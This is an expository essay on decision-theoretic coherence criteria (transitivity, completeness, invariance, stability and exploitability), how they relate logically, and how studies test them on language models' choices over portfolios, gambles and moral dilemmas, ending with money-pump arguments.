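# Logical independence among coherence criteria: transitivity, completeness, invariance, exploitability and stability

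## The five criteria and what it means for them to be independent

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its preferences or choices fit together. Theorists have spelled this out in several ways. They may require that the agent's preferences never run in a circle, that it can rank any two options, that its choices stay the same when a question is reworded, that they stay the same when the question is repeated, or that nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to lose it money. Philosophers and economists developed these criteria for people and idealised agents, and researchers now use them to test language models.

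An agent can get the highest possible score on one of these tests and the lowest on another. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, by answering "A" or "B". One test checked whether a model's pairwise choices among three portfolios fit a single ranking. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 1.000, the maximum. Another test offered the same portfolio under both letters, so a model with no bias toward either letter would pick each half the time and score 1. Claude scored 0.000 because it gave practically the same letter every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.000 and 0.009 on the same two tests.

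Whether Claude 4.6 Sonnet is "coherent" on this evidence depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for different properties. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, two conditions defined below. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) looks at how often preferences among three randomly drawn tasks form a cycle. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's stated probabilities. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the share of a model's error that comes from variance between samples rather than from consistent bias, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no incoherence.

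A result about one of these properties can easily be mistaken for a result about another. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences grow more coherent as models get larger, while Hägele and colleagues found larger models more incoherent in several settings. The two groups measured different quantities, so their findings need not conflict. A critic on LessWrong, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accused Hägele and colleagues of taking advantage of the everyday sense of "incoherence". One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Hägele and colleagues now write "error incoherence".

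### Definitions

The basic object is the *preference relation*, the record of which options an agent ranks above, below or level with which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of building it from one notion, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. Two options can then stand in one of these ways:

- If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent has a *strict preference* for A, written A ≻ B. The same goes for B with the letters swapped.
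- If both hold, the agent is *indifferent*.
- If neither holds, there is a *preferential gap*.

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent favours neither option. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes them by what happens when one option gets slightly worse. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the orange if the apple now costs a penny, but someone who cannot compare them will probably still be unable to do so at the new price.

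A *choice probability* is how often an agent picks A over B when asked the same question many times. Deriving a preference relation from choice probabilities requires a rule. Buchanan and Foster count A as strictly preferred to B whenever A is the more probable choice, which treats an agent that picks A 51 percent of the time the same as one that picks it 99 percent of the time.

*Transitivity* holds if, whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C, also A ≽ C. The most obvious violation is a *cycle*, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a model that, in a set of moral dilemmas, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. *Acyclicity*, the absence of such chains, is weaker than transitivity. Suppose a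 drinker who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle.

*Completeness* holds if, for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person stuck between the apple and the orange fails it. Published completeness scores often measure something else. Buchanan and Foster's score is the probability that a model answers with one of the letters on the menu. Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other words. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy, although an agent that is indifferent between all options is complete but not decisive.

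*Invariance* holds if choices stay the same when the options' descriptions, labels or positions change. Claude's preference for one letter violates it. So do most of the results in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which derived rankings of moral principles from trade-offs between them. Presenting each trade-off in reverse order changed the ranking, or produced a violation of transitivity, in 26 of 30 sets. In one set, a principle fell from first place to second from last.

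*Stability* covers two properties. *Repeatability* means that the same question, asked again under the same conditions, gets the same answer. *Persistence* means that choice probabilities stay the same over time or over the course of a conversation. An agent that picks tea over coffee 60 percent of the time, this year and next, is persistent but not repeatable. An agent that always picks tea this month and always picks coffee next month is repeatable within each month but not persistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses "order stability" and "label stability" for what this report calls kinds of invariance.

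*Exploitability* is the only one of the five criteria that names a failure. An agent is exploitable if some sequence of offers that it would accept leaves it with a sure loss. The sequence is called a money pump if it consists of trades based on the agent's preferences, and a Dutch book if it consists of bets based on its stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar give a small example of a Dutch book. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's daily return would fall between zero and one standard deviation below it, 0.3833 that it would fall between zero and one standard deviation above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either range. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the wide one therefore gains about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

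### What each criterion is a property of

| Criterion | What has the property | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A preference relation | Rankings of at least three options |
| Completeness | A preference relation | A way to tell gaps from indifference |
| Invariance | A map from descriptions to choices | The same options in two or more presentations |
| Repeatability | A distribution over samples | The same question, many times |
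| Persistence | Distributions at different times | Choice probabilities at two or more times |
| Exploitability | A policy facing a sequence of offers | Offers, and the agent's responses to them |

A preference relation doesn't record how the options were worded, so anyone who builds one from a model's answers has to decide what to do when the answers change with the wording. The usual choice is to average out the change. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair to the model in both orders and pool the answers. Buchanan and Foster take the log-odds of answering "A" in the original presentation, subtract the log-odds of answering "A" after the portfolios have swapped letters, and halve the result. Any constant bias towards the letter A appears in both terms and cancels.

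Comparing choices under both letter orders can cancel even a large bias toward one letter, as a hypothetical agent shows. The agent assigns scores of 4, 2 and 0 to portfolios X, Y and Z, adds 6 to whichever is labelled A, and chooses with log-odds equal to the difference. With X as A and Y as B, the log-odds of "A" are 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. With the letters swapped, they are 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. Half of 8 − 4 is 2, the true difference in score, and the same calculation recovers the true difference for the other pairs. The corrected relation is X ≻ Y ≻ Z, which is transitive. But when X appears under both letters, the log-odds are 6, so the agent answers "A" 99.75 percent of the time, which is a score of 0.005 on Buchanan and Foster's scale. "A" is its more likely answer for every pairing of these portfolios, in either order. Real models are less extreme. Buchanan and Foster found that the letter decided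 the outcome only when the portfolios were identical or nearly so, and when they are identical the bias causes no loss.

### Logical independence

One criterion does not imply another if some possible agent, however unrealistic, satisfies the first and violates the second. The agent with the letter habit therefore shows that transitivity of the corrected relation does not imply invariance. Invariance does not imply transitivity either, because an agent that always picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, regardless of letters or order, satisfies invariance and violates transitivity. The two criteria are thus logically independent.

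Neither transitivity nor completeness implies the other. An agent with a preference gap between every two different options is transitive, because it never has two preferences to chain together, but it is incomplete. The agent with cyclic preferences over X, Y and Z is complete, because it ranks every pair, but intransitive.

There are twenty separate questions about whether one of the five criteria implies another. Even if the answer to all twenty is no, an agent may not be able to show all 32 combinations of passes and failures. For example, none of the statements "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the coins match" implies any other, but any two together imply the third, so two heads that don't match are impossible. Several coherence criteria can likewise guarantee something together that none of them guarantees alone. Representation theorems have this form,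 since they state which set of conditions together makes behaviour equivalent to the pursuit of some well-defined objective.

An intermediate claim is that no criterion follows from the other four combined. This is what mathematicians usually mean when they call a set of axioms independent. Proving it takes five agents, each of which fails a different criterion and satisfies the other four. This establishes more than twenty separate counterexamples would, one for each possible implication from one criterion to another, but much less than 32 agents covering every combination of criteria satisfied and failed.

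### Statistical independence

Logical independence doesn't determine how often the criteria occur together in existing agents, which has to be measured by correlations across a population. For example, coherence in Andrews and Sarkar's sense does not imply accurate forecasting. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent, because nobody can make a Dutch book against it, but its forecasts are useless. Yet across their fifteen models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence alone would therefore be a good guide to which of two such models forecasts better, though a model trained specifically to avoid Dutch books might be an exception.

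In Buchanan and Foster's scores for the twelve models, sensitivity to labels has a correlation of only about 0.24 with another failure, in which adding a clearly inferior third portfolio shifts the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster nevertheless write that the two covary strongly. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on labels and 0.802 on the third-portfolio test, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327. Transitivity scores offer little basis for measuring correlation, since eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95.

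### What the claims depend on

Whether one criterion implies another depends on how the criteria are defined, and small choices in the definitions matter. The letter-loving agent scored 0.005 for its treatment of identical portfolios at a sampling temperature of 1, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 6, the same agent scores 0.54, even though its ranking of the portfolios is unchanged.

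Whether preferences are transitive also depends on what counts as the same option. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is one option. If staying at home instead of going to Rome is a different option from staying at home instead of mountaineering, which might be cowardly, there are four options and no cycle. Without a limit on such distinctions, any violation by any agent could be explained away. Invariance similarly depends on what counts as the same question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, required rankings to agree across three wordings of a request for an evaluation, but expected them to diverge under a fourth, about what would suit an audience.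 If the fourth wording is a different question, that divergence does not violate invariance. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends testing a model within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear why probabilities should agree across roles.

Exploitability requires the most outside assumptions. Linking a preference relation to a loss requires assuming that the agent acts on its preferences, that it will pay at least a little for what it prefers, and that it either takes offers one at a time or looks ahead in some specified way. Stated probabilities require a similar assumption. The models in Andrews and Sarkar's study answered questions about stocks, but nobody offered them a bet, so calling their probabilities exploitable assumes that a model would trade at prices that match its stated probabilities. A forecaster that gave the same three numbers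 but declined every bet would lose nothing.

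## Transitive preferences with variable choices, and repeatable choices that form a cycle

Imagine an employer who compares job applicants two at a time. She knows that intelligence tests are imprecise, so when two scores differ by three points or less, she ignores the scores and picks the more experienced applicant. When the gap is larger, she picks the applicant with the higher score. Applicant A has a score of 120 and six years of experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. She picks A over B and B over C because of their experience, but C over A because of the test scores. She would make the same choices every time, and they form a cycle. Tversky (1969) discusses this kind of rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, in *Intransitivity of Preferences*.

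Her colleague ranks the applicants A, B, C but follows his ranking only 55 percent of the time, whichever pair he sees. When asked the same question twice, he gives the same answer with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, barely above chance. Yet he picks A over B, B over C and A over C more often than not, so his majority choices are transitive. Neither repeatability nor transitivity, then, implies the other.

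The employer is a clear case because no ranking of the applicants fits her choices. It is harder to classify the colleague, since the two leading rules for judging whether choice probabilities are transitive can give different results for the same agent.

### Majorities and mixtures

Write P(AB) for the probability that an agent picks A when the options are A and B, so that P(BA) = 1 − P(AB). Tversky counts A as preferred to B when P(AB) is at least one half. Transitivity then becomes *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires, for every three options:

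if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½.

Under the same two conditions, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(AC) to be at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC). Many rating systems assume something even stronger. In the version that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, every option has a merit score, and the choice probability increases with the difference between two scores. A's lead over C is therefore the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. With the usual logistic function, an agent that picks A over B and B over C 55 percent of the time would pick A over C 59.9 percent of the time. The colleague's flat 55 percent satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but fits no such scores, because A's lead over C would have to equal its lead over B, which would give B and C equal scores.

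All of these conditions treat variation as errors in following one ranking. In a *mixture model*, the agent instead draws a transitive ranking at random from some distribution each time it chooses, and follows that ranking without error. P(AB) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

The mixture model has a testable consequence, the *triangle inequality*:

0 ≤ P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

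This is because the middle expression is always 0 or 1 for an agent with one fixed ranking. For example, the order A, B, C gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the order A, C, B gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A mixture's value is a weighted average of the values for the six possible rankings, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The employer's cycle gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the reverse cycle gives −1. Conversely, if there are at most five options and every triple satisfies the inequality, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those choice probabilities. With six or more options, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

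Weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model are logically independent, and proving this takes two examples. The first is an agent who fits a mixture but has cyclic majorities. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, so her order is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Two of the three orders put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore fails, although the adviser never has a cyclic preference and the triangle sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Social choice theorists know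 the same pattern as Condorcet's paradox, in which three voters with transitive rankings produce a cyclic majority.

Suppose an agent picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time and A over C 55 percent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, because the majority choices follow the order A, B, C. But no mixture of rankings can produce these frequencies, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 1.25, and for a mixture this total is at most 1. If A is above B in 90 percent of the rankings and B is above C in 90 percent, both are true in at least 80 percent, and A is above C in all of those. The agent would therefore have to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

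Strong stochastic transitivity closes this gap, at least for sets of five or fewer options. If P(AC) is no smaller than P(AB) or P(BC), then P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is at most the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC), so it cannot exceed 1. It also cannot fall below 0, because P(AB) and P(BC) are each at least one half. An agent that satisfies the strong condition over such a set therefore fits some mixture.

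Choice probabilities that fit a mixture of transitive orders don't establish that an agent has a stable order, or even that it is ever transitive. The colleague's probabilities fit an agent that holds the order A, B, C 55 percent of the time and the opposite order 45 percent of the time. The adviser's probabilities fit an agent that follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A on two thirds of days and the reverse cycle on the others. That agent is never transitive, yet it makes each choice in the first cycle two thirds of the time, just as the adviser does. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses nearly the same example to argue that researchers should analyse the pattern of answers within each round of questions instead of the separate choice probabilities.

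Birnbaum's remedy works only if something holds the agent's state fixed for the length of a round, as the day of the week does for the adviser. Nothing does this for a language model that gets each question in a fresh conversation. Its answers are independent of one another, so they provide no information beyond the choice probabilities, which can't distinguish an agent that is always transitive from one that never is.

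### How often single samples form a cycle

A common shortcut is to ask about each pair once and count the triples that come out cyclic. If the answers are independent, the probability of a cycle is

P(AB) × P(BC) × P(CA) + P(BA) × P(CB) × P(AC),

one term for each direction. For an agent that tosses a coin each time, both terms are 1/8, so a quarter of all triples are cyclic. For an agent that follows a fixed order with the same probability p on every pair, the formula reduces to p(1 − p). The colleague, at 55 percent, produces cycles in 24.75 percent of triples, and someone who follows the same order 95 percent of the time produces them in 4.75 percent. Their rankings are identical.

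| Agent | P(AB), P(BC), P(AC) | Same answer twice | Weak | Strong | Mixture | Cyclic single samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 1, 1, 0 | 100% | Fails | Fails | Fails | 100% |
| Colleague | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 50.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes | 24.8% |
| Firm order | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 90.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes | 4.8% |
| Coin | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | Passes | Passes | Passes | 25% |
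| Adviser | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 55.6% | Fails | Fails | Passes | 33.3% |
| Firm steps, weak jump | 0.9, 0.9, 0.55 | 71.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails | 37% |

The share of cyclic samples therefore depends on both indecision and intransitivity, so it can rank agents in the wrong order. The agent with firm steps and a weak jump has transitive majorities but produces more cycles than the adviser, whose majorities are cyclic. A falling cycle rate, such as Wang and colleagues found in more capable models, may likewise reflect only firmer preferences.

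By the formula, at most a third of the samples from a triple can be cyclic if the agent is a mixture of rankings, and at most half if its majorities are weakly transitive. A rate of 60 percent on a single triple, measured over many repetitions, would rule out both models, but a rate below a third would rule out neither.

If a researcher asks the colleague about each pair several times and records the majority answer, the share of triples that look cyclic falls slowly. It is 24.4 percent with three repetitions per pair and about 13 percent with 101, and it takes roughly a thousand repetitions to bring it below 0.1 percent. The employer's share stays at 100 percent throughout, and the adviser's rises towards 100 percent.

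Adding more options makes the shortcut worse. Tversky, crediting the psychologist H. W. Morrison, points out that with k options, even an agent built to be as cyclic as possible can make at most a share (k + 1) / [4(k − 2)] of its triples cyclic, a bound that is exact when k is odd. The maximum is 100 percent for three options, 50 percent for five, 40 percent for seven and 25.8 percent for 101. As the number of options grows, this maximum approaches the share expected from choosing by coin flip. Tversky advised repeating a few well-chosen comparisons many times.

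The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far an agent is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who, with one exception, prefers higher integers to lower ones from 0 to 101. There is one cycle if the exception is preferring 0 to 2, and there are a hundred if it is preferring 0 to 101, but in both cases reversing one choice restores a ranking.

### Whether people have cyclic preferences

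Tversky tested whether he could produce reliable cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents and by 1/24 in the chance of winning. He showed the chance of winning only as a shaded sector on a disc. He expected some people to ignore the tiny difference in odds between neighbours and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. In a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he identified eight who seemed to do this, and each of them then made every comparison twenty times over five weeks.

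One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 percent of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of the six violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test. Tversky concluded that random variation could not explain the students' behaviour.

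Regenwetter and colleagues dispute this on statistical and conceptual grounds. They cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found only one significant violation when it used the correct distribution for the test. They also argue that cyclic majorities are compatible with transitive preferences that change, as the adviser example shows. When they tested Tversky's data against the mixture model instead, the data from six students fell outside it, but only one student's did so significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two violated the mixture model significantly, both from the same person.

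In the replication, the number of cyclic triples was also a poor guide to whether a data set violated the mixture model. Each data set contained 200 triples. The two that violated the model had 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while twelve of the others had more than 29. The highest count, 55, came from a person whose choices were consistent with the model. That is 27.5 percent of the triples, close to the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each choice.

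These results weaken the evidence for cyclic preferences but don't establish that people's preferences are transitive. Choices near fifty-fifty satisfy the triangle inequality automatically, because the sum must stay between 0 and 1 if every choice probability lies between one third and two thirds. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but doubts that people's repeated answers are independent, as the analysis assumes. One of Tversky's students explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close together and the higher probability when they were far apart. His explanation fits the employer's rule much better than it fits a ranking that shifts from day to day.

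Other gambles give stronger evidence. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances for each amount in a lottery. Each lottery pays 5 dollars on average. The probability is 5/9 that A pays more than B, that B pays more than C, and that C pays more than A, so anyone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will repeat the same cycle of choices every time. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with noise.

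### Tests on language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles like Tversky's to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of gambles, six ways of writing the odds and prizes, both orders of presentation and ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. For each combination of Llama version, gamble set and format, they compared weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model each with an unconstrained alternative. Of the 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model.

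The absence of failures among the base models may mean that they have transitive preferences, or just that they have hardly any preferences. The conditions are demanding in one respect: Song and colleagues note that with five options, only 12 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5 percent fit a mixture. But the sets that fit include everything close to fifty-fifty, and the design pushed choices in that direction by adding together the answers from both presentation orders. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pick each gamble in exactly ten of twenty trials and satisfy both conditions.

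A later experiment from the same research group keeps the results for each presentation order separate. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether models rank seven kinds of moral violation, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each question paired two short scenes and asked which was morally worse. One scene had a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and another had the US ambassador in Britain joking about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers took the scenes from an existing psychology database and sorted them into six blocks from more to less severe. Within each block, they presented all 21 pairs of violation types in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each of five models. They read each probability directly from the model's distribution over its first word of output rather than estimating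 it by asking repeatedly.

They then checked each set against three conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity, which they call the weak utility model, requires the majority choices to follow one order. Their high certainty model requires the agent to follow one order at least 90 percent of the time on every pair. For the mixture model, they searched for a weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven items that would reproduce all 21 probabilities.

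| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | One order at 90% or more | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Whether 36 out of 60 is a good score depends on the comparison. The researchers stress how often the models fell short, but models choosing at random would almost never have passed, because only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of majorities over seven items are transitive. A set also fails if just one of its 35 triples is cyclic, even when the majorities involved are 51 percent. The models' choices evidently have a good deal of structure, but they often don't form a complete ranking.

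DeepSeek comes closest to combining transitive preferences with variable choices. In nine of its 12 sets, a single order matches the majority choice on all 21 pairs, but in none of those nine does the model follow that order at least 90 percent of the time on every pair. One pair below 90 percent is enough to fail this stricter test, so DeepSeek may still have been decisive about most pairs. GPT-5.2 passed the stricter test in six sets, although it satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in only one more set than DeepSeek.

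The sampling temperature partly determines how repeatable such a model's choices are. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more probable answer, so DeepSeek's nine transitive sets would become perfectly repeatable orders, and a model with the adviser's probabilities would become as rigidly cyclic as the employer. Changing the temperature never moves a choice probability across one half, so it does not affect weak stochastic transitivity. But it can change whether a model fits a mixture. For example, the agent with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 had a triangle sum of 1.25. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.75 and 0.525 and lowers the sum to 0.975, which passes. At a high enough temperature, all 60 sets would fit a mixture, so the count of 13 is specific to the experiment's temperature of 1.

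The first-word method also limits the results because it excluded models that do not reveal their probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude, and required the researchers to switch off reasoning. Models that can deliberate before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, and this experiment does not show whether deliberation would make their choices more transitive. The researchers used human ratings to sort the scenes by moral principle and severity. The models may not share those ratings, but this matters less for the transitivity tests, because whether 21 probabilities fit an order does not depend on what the scenes are supposed to represent.

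### What pooling does

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average fits the mixture model even though none of its 12 separate sets does. Read without the separate sets, the averages suggest that models from four companies share a stable moral hierarchy.

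If two sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture, so does their average. The average can also fit a mixture when neither set does. Suppose an agent follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A under one presentation order and the reverse cycle under the other. Each set is as intransitive as possible, but their average is one half for every pair, which passes every test except the one for high certainty.

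Majorities are less predictable, because averaging can create or destroy weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities for choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. The probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in the first set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in the second. The majorities follow the order A, B, C in the first set and B, C, A in the second. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majorities form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

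The claim that the pooled rankings match none of the separate sets is slightly too strong. It holds for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the study's detailed results show that GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as the one it gave in the fourth severity block, under both presentation orders. Averaging over presentation orders is a poor way to test whether a preference exists, though it is a sensible way to estimate one already believed to exist.

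### Variation as a spread over permissible rankings

Some variation in a model's answers might be desirable. Reasonable people disagree about whether disloyalty is worse than disrespect for authority, and Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that cycles, which researchers usually treat as noise around a single ranking, can also come from pooling several coherent rankings, and that a suitable statistical model can recover the separate rankings from the pooled answers. A model that looks inconsistent may therefore be drawing on several coherent rankings rather than wavering about one.

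The moral choices test this idea fairly directly, and the results count against it. If a model's answers were draws from a set of rankings, its choice probabilities would fit a mixture, but 47 of the 60 sets do not. The stronger evidence is that none of the 24 sets with cyclic majorities, which the hypothesis is supposed to explain, fits a mixture. The adviser's pattern is logically possible, but it does not occur in these sets. All 13 sets that do fit a mixture have transitive majorities, which a single order with some variation would explain equally well.

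A defender might reply that the models draw a permissible ranking and then make occasional mistakes in applying it. Such mistakes could explain a failure of the mixture test only if they are more common on some pairs than on others. Equally common mistakes pull all the probabilities towards one half, and a mixture that moves towards one half remains a mixture. But an agent that picks A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, and A over C only 90 percent of the time, has a triangle sum of 1.08. It fails the mixture test even though it has a very firm order, so the failure is hardly a sign of incoherence. Uneven mistakes could explain some of the 23 sets that have transitive majorities but fit no mixture, though they are a much less natural explanation for the cyclic sets.

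Passing the test would not vindicate a model either. The mixture model allows every ranking, including ones that nobody would defend, and even choosing by coin flip fits it perfectly. A serious version of the hypothesis has to name the permissible rankings in advance. That makes it far easier to refute, because the model should give the same answer every time wherever the permissible rankings all agree about a pair. For example, if every permissible ranking treats torturing animals as worse than telling a rude joke, a model that picks torture as the worse act with only 90 percent probability contradicts the hypothesis.

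The variation must also depend on the right things. The adviser's choices look erratic only to someone who doesn't know where she teaches, and once the student learns her timetable he can predict them all. In the moral experiment, the order of the two scenes mattered in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in eight of them it changed whether the majorities were transitive. GPT-5.2 gave consistent results in three of its six blocks, DeepSeek in one, and the other three models in none. No moral view makes the order of the scenes a reason to judge one act worse than another, even if a model like this could be described as having two rankings and using one or the other depending on the order.

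## Cyclic preferences that cannot be exploited

A fixed cycle, such as the employer's choices among her job applicants, looks expensive. The classic argument that it is expensive comes from an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955 and that *Money-Pump Arguments* retells. A newly appointed professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead offer her B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because rank matters more to her than $500, but she prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the lower rank. For a $20 bribe, the dean lets her swap A for C. She then pays him another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

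Her preferences alone don't produce this loss. The argument also needs these premises:

- She acts on her preference between any two contracts.
- She still prefers each swap after paying the fee.
- She judges each swap as if it were the only choice she would ever make.
- She ignores what she held before.
- She meets someone who can make the whole series of offers.

A LessWrong post, *A confusion about preference orderings*, gives a similar list and adds that the agent must be able to trade the options, so nobody can money-pump a person whose cyclic preferences are about which century to have been born in.

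### Refusing to trade and refusing to pay

Suppose the professor ranks the contracts in a cycle whenever someone asks, but always keeps the one she has. Her preferences are cyclic and nobody can exploit her, so cycles do not logically imply exploitability. The example is unsatisfying, though, because she would also refuse to swap her contract for an identical one with a $1,000 bonus, and rankings that never affect what she does may not count as preferences.

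She might instead accept free swaps but refuse to pay for them. Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a tiny amount for it. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. An exploiter could try to shrink the fee by charging a dollar with a small probability, but he would need a physical device to generate that probability, and there may be a limit to how small a probability such a device can produce.

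This escape works in fewer cases than it seems to, because the dean doesn't have to charge for every swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that one fee is enough. He can charge for the swap she wants most and offer the other two for free. She is safe only if all three of her preferences are too weak to justify the smallest possible fee, which isn't true of someone who cares about a $1,000 difference in salary.

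### Looking ahead

The professor does better if she knows all three offers in advance and a refusal ends the trading. She can then use *backward induction*, which means working out her last choice first and using it to settle the earlier ones. If she reaches the third offer, she will hold B, having paid $40, and will pay another $20 for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A, having paid $60 in total. She will refuse it, because she already holds C at that point and prefers C to A. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves her with C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A, so she makes that one trade and stops. The decision theory course text *Risk* reaches the same result with a fee of a penny per trade.

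Adding more offers doesn't help the dean. Suppose he announces 99 of them, going repeatedly around the loop. She would accept the last offer, so she would refuse the one before it, so she would accept the one before that, and so on back to the first. If the number of offers is odd, she makes one swap and stops. If it is even, she refuses the first offer and keeps A. Either way, she pays at most one fee and never completes the loop.

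### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different solution, *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when she would have chosen differently without it. The professor could decide at the start to keep A whatever the dean offers, or to take C and stop there.

Planning does not protect her if she is not resolute. Suppose she would be content with any of the three contracts and plans to get B through the first two swaps, but reconsiders at every step. Once she has B, she can only keep it or pay another fee to get A back, so she pays.

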